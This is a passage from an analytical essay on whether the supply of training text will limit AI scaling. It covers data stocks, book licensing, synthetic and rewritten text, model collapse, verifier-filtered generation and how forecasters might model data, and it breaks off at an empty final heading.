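Sparse models need more text for a different reason. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of its blocks of parameters. Compute depends on the parameters in use, so a developer can give the model many more parameters in total for the same compute, and all of them need training data. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov cites measurements that put the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters at about three times that of an ordinary model when one parameter in 8 is active, and about six times when one in 32 is active. Nesov starts from a ratio of 40, which Meta had measured for its largest Llama 3 model, so his estimates for sparse models are 120 and 240.

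The formula $C = 6D^2/r_p$, where $r_p$ is the number of tokens per active parameter, gives the budget at which each kind of model would use all 300 trillion tokens:

| Kind of model | Tokens per active parameter | Budget (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Overtrained fivefold | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Sparse, 1 in 8 active | 120 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Sparse, 1 in 32 active | 240 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
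| Overtrained a hundredfold | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

Nesov expected the chips available in 2026 to allow runs of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, for which the sparser design would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. A developer might reach that total by training on 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but Nesov doubts this would work well and thinks developers would use the compute for something else, such as video.

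He also expects compute growth to slow at about the same time. Spending on a single training system can't continue to more than double every year, and once it stops, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one from 2022 to 2028, would then take 22 years. The post doesn't mention that this slowdown would partly ease the shortage of text. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the need for text grows by just 18 percent a year.

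In the comments, two readers disagreed about how much a model learns from additional text, which bears on how much a shortage would hurt. One suspected that huge datasets are already repetitive, since ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more than how to describe a church. The other replied that the world has a long tail of rare things, some of which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens, and that more text, even dull text, gives a model another chance to learn about them. If the second reader is right, a shortage of text would mainly limit what a model learns about rare things, and average loss would barely reflect that.

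### What developers have used so far

The largest training sets with a published size in 2025 were 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both of which Nesov's post cites. The trend in the 2022 paper would have reached about 10 trillion by then. So demand ran well ahead of that forecast, and developers still found the text, because they used filtered web pages that the first estimate had left out. (Qwen3's total includes a good deal of synthetic text.)

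Public collections are of similar size. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin combined 152 datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens, mostly from a handful of open-source developers. The team removed 2.13 trillion duplicate tokens, sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, and used just over a thousand small training runs to work out how often to draw on each group. A single $r$ for all text does not account for the fact that some documents are worth repeating many times and others hardly at all.

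Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would total 200 trillion before any discount, which is well within Epoch AI's range for the whole stock. The companies with the most capable models seldom publish their dataset sizes, so outsiders can't tell which company is closest to the limit.

### Private text, books and recordings

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to a high estimate for the public web would triple the total, but delay the date when text runs out by only a year and a half. The team doubted that developers would gain even that much time, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, most posts are lower in quality than web pages, and competing companies own the platforms.

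Paying people to write text at this scale is impractical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Books are a more realistic source of text, and AI companies have been buying them in bulk. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on the trade in used books, describes orders of a thousand to a million volumes through ISBNdb, a company that began as a book catalogue. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and send the remains for recycling. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in this way. Booksellers noticed that the buyers did not care about subject or price.

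If a book averages 100,000 tokens, two million books contain 0.2 trillion tokens, about half a percent of Llama 4 Scout's training set. All 111 million titles in ISBNdb's catalogue would come to only 11 trillion. The buyers presumably want books for their quality, and because a book printed before 2022 can't contain text from a chatbot.

Transcribing recordings yields relatively little text. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is about 12,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take more than 80 million hours. Training on video frames as well provides more tokens. Epoch AI counts a second of video as about 30 tokens, or 108,000 an hour, but still concluded that the world's images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage.

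### Prices, permissions and AI-written pages

The 2024 estimate counts what is on the public web, and website owners have since gained more control over who may collect it. They can increasingly allow search crawlers while blocking crawlers that gather training data (Lorica, 2026, *Something changed in how AI gets fed*). One system, still being tested, lets a site offer crawlers access for a price. An academic publisher recently let AI research products look things up in selected books but did not allow training on them.

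American courts have so far made training on books more expensive without forbidding it. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan purchased books for training, but not to download some seven million pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. That month publishers including Hachette and Elsevier sued Google for training its Gemini models on books they had licensed to it for limited purposes such as Google Books. Meta faces a similar suit over pirated copies, and Alsup's ruling will not decide either case.

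A publishing executive quoted by TMTPost says the usual offer for a permanent training licence is about 10 dollars per book, and calls it economically unattractive. At that price, licences for all 111 million titles would cost 1.1 billion dollars, an eighth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If data became scarce enough, developers could afford to offer much more.

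AI-written pages are a harder problem because licensing can't solve it. The Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release, according to Lorica. Stanford's *AI Index*, cited by TMTPost, puts the AI-written share of new content since early 2025 at just over half. Human-written text on the web is probably growing more slowly than before, though the web as a whole may still be growing as fast.

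### "Peak data" and the record since

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told the NeurIPS conference that AI had reached "peak data" and that pre-training as people knew it would end.

Figures that OpenAI's chief scientist released two years later give this some support. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, as a geometric average, and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent. At the average pace of 2022 to 2025, that improvement would have taken three and a half years, so OpenAI's models probably improved little on this measure for a long while after GPT-4.

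The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain analysed came next. According to Pachocki, the model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pre-training had only become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. He would still like to see the losses plotted against training compute. That plot matters most for judging whether there is a data wall, because a shortage of text would make each extra FLOP less useful, and a plot against time can hide this if a company adds compute quickly enough.

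Finished models have kept improving without a pause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

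The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of two. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80 percent reliability, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long.

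AI progress in 2024 and early 2025 came largely from post-training, so it is weak evidence against the data wall. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. So time horizons could have kept growing for a while even if Sutskever had been completely right that text was running out.

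Gains of that kind are easiest to get where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. These gains may also run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an earlier 2026 update, put growth at ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. That growth rate is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

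Post-training, however, can't explain the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss. Pre-training itself improved, so the strong form of the 2024 claim, that it could not improve further, was wrong. We can't tell from the figures whether OpenAI found more human text, generated synthetic text or got more out of the text it already had.

Most of the training runs in the Epoch AI projection have not happened yet. According to Kaplan's post, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that set new records. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and 63 trillion at Nesov's ratio for very sparse models. A public collection like Marin's is enough for the first, and three passes over it are enough for the second. If compute grows fivefold a year from $10^{26}$ FLOP, a run would use up 300 trillion tokens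 in about two years with the sparser design and in about three and a half years at the Chinchilla ratio. Companies that train bigger models will reach that point sooner.

An evaluation done inside a developer also found no sign of a shortage, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and saw no bottleneck that would stop them from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check how closely anyone looked at the supply of data.

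### Robotics, where the data was never there

Developers of language models started with decades of writing that people had put online for other reasons, but there was no comparable data for robots. Almost nobody records the forces and joint angles involved in folding a shirt, and a person steering a robot through the motions produces one hour of data per hour of work.

Developers in 2026 turned to video of people. One company that Lorica describes trained on more than a million hours of it. Another group started with about 1,900 hours filmed from the wearer's point of view. Its software maps the movements onto a robot's body, draws robot arms into the picture and discards results that look wrong, which yields more than 18,000 hours of robot training data. The group then mixes this data with demonstrations on real robots. A third developer trains its system on human and robot video together,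 then on recorded robot movements, and then adapts it to a particular machine.

Most of the work is in the conversion. For the million-hour project, engineers had to increase processing from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week and cut the time needed to prepare new data for training from two days to under a minute.

The quantities are still tiny next to text. At Epoch AI's 30 tokens a second, a million hours of video is about 0.1 trillion tokens, less than 0.5% of Marin's collection. The 18,000 hours still show only the activities in the original 1,900, so the extra hours add nothing about kitchens that nobody filmed. Robotics developers have got around a far worse shortage than language models face by converting recordings of people, but they still need real robots to complete the process.

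## Can compute be turned into training data?

Robotics developers already use compute to make training data by turning video of people into video of robots. Language model developers do something similar with text, which gives forecasters who track compute their strongest reply to critics who say they neglect data. If generated data trains a model as well as human writing does, these forecasters don't need a separate estimate for data.

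Developers make data by having a model rewrite existing documents, write new ones, or attempt tasks, in which case they keep only the attempts that a checker accepts. The reply is stronger for some of these methods than for others because any new information comes from a different source in each.

### Can computation add information?

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule the whole idea out. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $X$ the human text a generator learned from, and $Y$ the text it writes. If $Y$ depends on the world only through $X$, then

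$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. However much the generator writes, its output carries no more information about the world than the original text did.

The theorem ignores how hard the information is to extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. The rules of chess fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Those measures assume a learner with unlimited computing power that could work out perfect play from the rules alone.

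Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity. It measures how much structure a learner with a given amount of compute can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that learner. A rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Unlike classical information, epiplexity can grow through computation. In Conway's Game of Life, for instance, a few simple rules applied to a grid of cells produce shapes that travel across the grid. A learner that can't simulate every step can still learn how those shapes behave, a pattern not explicit in the rules.

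Generated text can therefore help a model in two ways. It can make something implicit in the old data easier to learn, or it can bring in information from outside the generator, such as the result of running a program. It can't supply a fact that nobody recorded. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this structure may be irrelevant to the developer's task.

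### Rewriting existing text

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a trillion-parameter model, describes how the company rewrote part of its training text. Software splits each long document into pieces of about 256 tokens, because a model that rewrites a long text all at once tends to lose material. A model then rewrites each piece with the earlier pieces as context, using prompts for different styles and points of view. Finally, the software joins the pieces and checks that the result means the same as the original.

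Rewriting an article adds few new facts. Any additions come from the rewriting model's own training and may include mistakes. Rewriting helps because it gives the model being trained more varied practice. A model trained only on "the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" has practised predicting the city from the country, and a version that begins with the city gives it practice predicting the country from the city.

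The cheaper alternative is to repeat the original text. Moonshot compared the two by training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text and testing it on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts on which phi-4 did so badly:

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The model read roughly the same amount of text each time, so rewriting worked better than repetition. But the first rewrite added 3.6 points, while the other nine together added only 1.6. In the full training set, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice.

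Rewriting has the most to offer when a model is large relative to its supply of text, because that is where repetition works worst. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeated tokens added nothing or did harm after eight passes when total training came to 5 tokens per parameter, but were still worth about 65 percent as much as fresh tokens at 300 tokens per parameter. A developer whose compute has outgrown the supply of text is closer to the 5-token case. Nobody seems to have measured rewritten text against fresh text in this way, so it is hard to say how many fresh tokens the tenth rewrite of a text replaces.

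### How much rewritten text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The rewritten text consisted of web pages that a 7-billion-parameter model had rephrased in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. With larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30 percent.

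The web text was unfiltered Common Crawl, which makes the speed-up less impressive. Rewriting a messy page as clear prose partly does what a filter would do, and a filter takes far less compute. Synthetic text also looked less favourable as models got larger, though the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a tougher comparison. They generated over a trillion tokens and measured the results against filtered datasets, including DCLM-Baseline, which did best of the four they tested. In most experiments, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens and then took 12 tests. The team rewrote well-filtered web pages into four formats and used them either alone or mixed half and half with pages of the same kind:

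| Rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Tutorials scored 12.3 on their own and the web pages used in the mixtures scored 11.8, but a mixture of the two scored 14.3, above DCLM-Baseline's 13.8. Models trained only on rewritten text did worse on tests of everyday language, and adding the web pages made up for that.

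The team also rewrote pages that an educational filter had rated 0 or 1 out of 5. Replacing half of the good pages with these rewritten bad ones raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. This may be the most useful result for a developer short of text, since filters discard most of the web and rewriting seems to make some of the discarded text usable.

Variety in the generated text mattered more than completeness. Qwen 3, a small generator, always produced a complete maths problem with a solution, while SmolLM2, another small generator, did so only 68 percent of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Its text was more varied, with at most three samples opening with identical wording, compared with 115 of 1,000 for Qwen.

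The best share of synthetic text in these experiments was 60 to 80 percent, about twice what Kang's team found, most likely because the two teams measured performance differently. Kang's team used loss on ordinary human writing, which favours training on that kind of writing. Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up largely of questions, and their synthetic text is full of questions. Tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points, which alone lifted the 12-test average by about 1.6 points. The gains are probably real, but part of them comes from synthetic text that resembles the tests.

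The evidence mostly suggests that rewriting is more than distillation, in which a student absorbs what a stronger model knows. Niklaus's team found that a generator with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, and that students with up to 6.2 billion parameters still gained around 5 points from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no further improvement. If a model can learn from text that a smaller model rewrote, the improvement can't come mainly from the smaller model's knowledge.

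Developers now rewrite text on a large scale. The contractor DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The synthetic tokens were part of a 20-trillion-token dataset, and Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from it. The report is good evidence that rewriting at this scale is practical, but weaker evidence that it improves a model, because Arcee did not train a second model without the synthetic text.

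### Writing new text and model collapse

A developer can also have a model write documents from scratch, as Microsoft did for the Phi models. Kang's team drew random keywords from web pages, had a model turn them into outlines, and then had it write textbook chapters for different kinds of readers. The keywords add some variety, but the content has to come from the writing model's parameters.

Synthetic textbooks were much less useful than rewritten web pages. Models trained on the textbooks alone had a clearly higher loss than models trained on web text. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbooks overtook those trained on pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind. The Phi models did benefit from training on textbook-style text, but mainly on tests of the skills their textbooks taught.

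If developers train each model on the previous model's output, errors can build up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears from the output first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data. Some of the damage comes from the models' limited size and imperfect training, but the main cause is that each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output, which causes errors even when each model learns perfectly.

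Suppose that one document in a million is about a certain rare disease. A model reproduces every frequency exactly and writes a million documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

If none does, neither the next model nor any model after it can learn about the disease. More topics can be lost this way with each generation, and later models can't recover them.

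To test this, the team fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, and fine-tuned the next model on the result. Later generations got steadily worse at predicting real articles, but the decline was minor when the team kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation. The test was harsher than necessary because the models generated text with a search method that favours the most probable wording, which removes variety faster than ordinary sampling.

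Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, and each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss rose with every generation. When the team added them to everything collected so far, loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data here was synthetic.)

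A simpler model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to the data, shows why keeping the data helps. At generation $i$, the newest batch is only one part in $i$ of the accumulated data. Its random error therefore moves the fit by $1/i$ as much as it would alone, and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. In multiples of the first model's error, the total comes to:

| Training data at each generation | Growth of error | After 10 generations | After 100 |
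|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data only, same size | $n$ | 10 | 100 |
| New synthetic data only, growing dataset | $\sum 1/i$ | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | $\sum 1/i^2$ | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The sum in the last row never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however long the process runs. So collapse is avoidable, but the final error is still higher than the 1.0 of a model trained once on the original data. The forecaster's reply requires generated data to make models better, and in this simple case a hundred rounds of generated data did not improve the model.

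*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It proves, again for simple models, that mixing synthetic data with real data generally harms performance unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and it finds that the harm can be greater for larger models. *Position* (2025), an essay on the competing meanings of "model collapse", traces much of the dispute to definitions. Some researchers use the term when error grows without limit, and others whenever a model does worse than it would have done on real data. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, whereas a developer who has run out of real text can add synthetic data without giving up any real data.

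The mixing experiments are a more direct test, because Kang's team also held the total fixed. A mixture that included rewritten text outperformed web text alone, which contradicts the general claim. The textbook results fit the collapse predictions better, probably because rewritten text stays close to a human document, while a textbook generated from a few keywords depends more on what the generator tends to write.

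### Attempts and a checker

Checked generation uses tasks whose answers can be judged by something other than the model that generates them. The model makes several attempts at a task, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the developer trains the model on the accepted ones. The improved model can then try harder tasks. Reinforcement learning environments use the same kind of check to give rewards during training.

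Suppose a generator model writes ten versions of a sorting program and only one works. A checker runs them to find out which one, and that information was not in the generator's output. Picking one of ten equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits. A student model trained on the working version gets those bits from the checker, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit it to what the generator had learned.

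*Mind the Gap* (2024) names three key factors in this kind of self-improvement, including varied attempts by the model and an informative checker. The attempts must differ because a checker can't choose among ten copies of the same answer. The paper measures how much the checker helps by the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the outputs are after checking than before.

A model can sometimes check its own answers without a separate program. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used a majority vote among a model's answers, as phi-4's developers did, and found on three sets of test problems that the vote was right more often than a single attempt. But if a model gives the right answer to a problem 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer, from a single misconception, 45 percent of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote almost every time when there are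 enough attempts. Training on the result then makes the model more confident in the misconception.

Even a good checker can let through mostly bad data when the task is hard. If a fraction $p$ of attempts are right, and the checker accepts a fraction $s$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted attempts that are right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With $s = 95\%$ and $f = 5\%$, a model that is right half the time gets training data that is 95 percent correct. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, that falls to 68 percent, and if it is right 1 percent of the time, to 16 percent. To keep the data 90 percent correct in that last case, the checker could accept only about one in a thousand wrong attempts. Checkers therefore need to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, which would teach a model the most.

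Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what an imperfect checker does over many rounds. Their model estimates an unknown quantity from data, and the checker accepts any data point close enough to its own estimate, which may be slightly off. At first, filtering helps because it removes much of the random error in the generated data. In the long run, the model's estimate settles on the checker's, whatever the true value is. Making the checker stricter changes how fast this happens but not where the estimate ends up.

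The team saw the early gains in an experiment with handwritten digits. An image generator trained on 500 real images produced blurry digits. After 40 rounds of generating images, filtering them and retraining, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degenerated. In effect, the filter's many yes-or-no judgements taught the generator what it would have learned from the other real images, so the method needed a checker that could already recognise a good digit.

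Proof checkers and the rules of chess have no such bias, so the theory places no limit on what a model can learn from them. AlphaZero kept turning compute into data for as long as its developers ran it. Models' recent discoveries in mathematics suggest that the same can happen outside games, and the forecaster's reply is strongest here. But developers still need tasks and checkers, which more compute doesn't automatically provide.

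### What a generated token costs

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter of the generator, and training on it takes about 6 for each parameter of the student. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes text for a student with 7 billion:

| Step | FLOP per token used | For a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 42 billion | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Generating, every attempt kept | 140 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
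| Generating, one attempt in ten kept | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The usual formula for training compute, $6ND$, counts only the first row. In the last case it gives $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but the whole project used 34 times as much. If the student matched a model trained on ordinary text with ten times the student's training compute, the method would seem to save 90 percent of the compute, even though the whole project used over three times as much as the ordinary model.

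Estimates of software progress can go wrong in the same way. An Epoch AI essay, for example, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a newer OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scores much higher on MMLU. That comparison alone suggests progress of 2 to 5 times a year. If larger models generated some of the newer model's training text, the comparison leaves out the compute used to generate it.

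For a generator with $G$ parameters, a student with $N$, a share $k$ of attempts kept and $E$ passes over the result, the ratio of generation to training compute is

$$\frac{2G/k}{6NE} = \frac{G}{3kEN}$$

In the example, this is 33 when the developer keeps one attempt in ten. It falls to about 3 if the student makes ten passes over the data, and falls further if the developer trains several students on the same text. If a model writes text for a successor of its own size and the developer keeps every token, generation adds a third to the compute needed for training.

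The formula leaves out the compute used to read source documents, which matters for rewriting. If a student with 1 billion parameters gets a third of its tokens from a generator seven times its size, each training token takes 6 billion FLOP to train on and an average of 4.7 billion to generate. Reading source pages of the same length adds another 4.7 billion. Including generation and reading reduces the 5-to-10-fold speed-up that Kang's team found to between 2 and 4 times, unless other models use the same text.

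Generating text can take more chip time than the FLOP count suggests, because a model generates one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. By Niklaus and colleagues' count, a 70-billion-parameter model took about 352,000 chip-hours to rewrite 400 billion tokens for an older dataset called REWIRE. Counting only the writing, that is $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per hour on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with almost $9 \times 10^{17}$ per hour when phi-4 trained on the same type of chip. Some of the gap comes from the time the model spent reading the source pages. Niklaus's team used a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to generate 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours.

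A frontier developer would have enough compute for rewriting. The developer described earlier, with 15 trillion tokens of text and a hundredfold increase in compute, would need 150 trillion tokens to keep the usual ratio. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web documents as encyclopedia articles, which shortened them from an average of 1,243 tokens to 708. If the developer's rewrites shrank by the same proportion, it would have to rewrite every document about 16 times. Reading and writing would take only about 8 percent of the new training budget, even with the previous 750-billion-parameter model as the generator. It is uncertain whether the sixteenth version of a document would teach the model anything, and Moonshot gained only a little from nine extra rewrites.

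Generating data can take far more compute when only outputs that pass a check are kept, because hard tasks have low success rates. If the same 750-billion-parameter model solved one task in a thousand, and its successor had ten times as many parameters, generating a token of accepted work would take 33 times as much compute as training the successor on it once.

### Facts, judgment and slow feedback

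None of these methods works well for facts about the world. A model can derive a theorem by reasoning, but it can't work out last year's winning lottery numbers that way. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested Google and OpenAI models on stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did well on facts that many people had written about. For somewhat less familiar facts, they could recognise a right answer but not produce it. They could neither recognise nor produce the most obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers.

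Compute could help with the middle group. Davidson's team also taught smaller models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and every model learned to recognise them before it could state them. A developer could therefore have a model guess repeatedly and keep the guesses it recognises as training data, which would strengthen its recall of facts it had half learned. This works only for facts already in the original training data.

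A model is also an unreliable judge of facts that have changed. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version and continued training, the models gave the new answer but also accepted the old one as correct. A developer who used such a model to check generated text would let outdated claims through. Checking against a database or a search engine would fix this, but the information would then come from the people who keep the records up to date.

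Judgment is harder to assess because there is no agreed answer to check against. A language model can often correctly rate a stronger model's essay above its own, so a model judge probably provides some useful signal. But if Yi's result carries over, a student model trained on a judge's choices ends up with the judge's preferences and blind spots. To improve on that, a developer would need better judges, which in law or medicine probably means paying experts.

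Some tasks have clear results that take a long time to arrive. A model could generate a thousand planting schedules for a farm in a few minutes, but testing them takes a growing season, so ten rounds of generating, testing and retraining would take ten years. More chips would not shorten that. A simulation could, if it were accurate, but someone has to build it and calibrate it with measurements from real fields. A model trained against it would also learn its errors.

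## What changes in a forecast when data is a separate input?

Extra compute can produce training data for some abilities but not for others. To account for this, a forecaster has to add data to the formula for effective compute, and where it goes in the formula matters a great deal if data ever stops improving.

### Three formulas

Let $Z$ be effective compute and $C$ training compute. The usual formula has one other factor, $S$, for software:

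$$Z = S \times C$$

$S$ covers both better algorithms and better data. If data stops improving, the forecaster keeps extending $S$ at its old rate and learns of the problem only when new models turn out worse than predicted.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts METR's time horizons without treating data as a separate input. In its model, the time horizon depends only on $S \times C$, where $S$ is software and $C$ is compute, and the growth of $S$ depends on the growth of experimental compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections, its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which moves the date when AI can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. A data shortage can't cause a similar delay in this model, because software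 keeps improving as long as experimental compute keeps growing.

Beren Millidge's proposal, to model data separately, splits software into $A$ for algorithms and $Q$ for data quality:

$$Z = A \times Q \times C$$

If $Q$ stops growing, effective compute grows more slowly from then on. But it does grow, and doubling the training compute still doubles it.

Data can also limit the other factors:

$$Z = \min(A \times Q \times C,\; L)$$

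$L$ is the largest amount of effective compute that the available data can support. The limit has no effect until a developer reaches it. After that, more chips don't help, and a better algorithm helps only if it raises $L$ by getting more out of each token.

### A worked slowdown

Patel and Han measured a 12.0-fold gain from newer data and a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is

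$$\frac{\ln 12.0}{\ln 12.0 + \ln 3.7} = 0.655$$

or about 66 percent. Suppose that software as a whole improves 3 times a year, roughly the published trend for pre-training, and that data supplies the same share of it. If the data part stops, $3^{0.345}$, or 1.46 times a year, remains.

Training compute grows fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so growth in effective compute falls from 15 to 7.3 times a year. The table follows the three formulas from the moment data stops improving, with $L$ set at 100 times the starting level:

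| Years | Data inside software | Data as a third factor | Data as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 225 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | 3,400 | 390 | 100 |
| 4 | 51,000 | 2,800 | 100 |

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, going from partial to full automation of cognitive tasks requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. That increase takes 3.4 years at the previous growth rate, and 4.6 years if data is a third factor that has stopped growing. If data is instead a hard limit, full automation is never reached.

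A data shortage would reduce the value of extra compute gradually. With text fixed at 15 trillion tokens, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that a hundredfold increase in compute is worth as much as a 22-fold increase with data scaled to match, and a thousandfold increase is worth as much as a 40-fold one. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first hundredfold increase takes almost three years, and growth over that period is worth about threefold a year. Over the next year and a half, it is worth only about 1.5-fold a year. A shortage would therefore look at first much like the loss of one factor, and a forecaster could easily mistake it for a modest, permanent slowdown.

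Whitfill and colleagues may have found a case of this while checking their model. When they plotted time horizon against compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon levelled off at the highest compute. The Llama models were all trained on the same text, so the largest had the least text per parameter. After the team used the Chinchilla formula to correct for such imbalances, a single slope explained 95 percent of the remaining variation, up from 91 percent. This is consistent with a limit on data, though two families are thin evidence.

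### Why this is only an illustration

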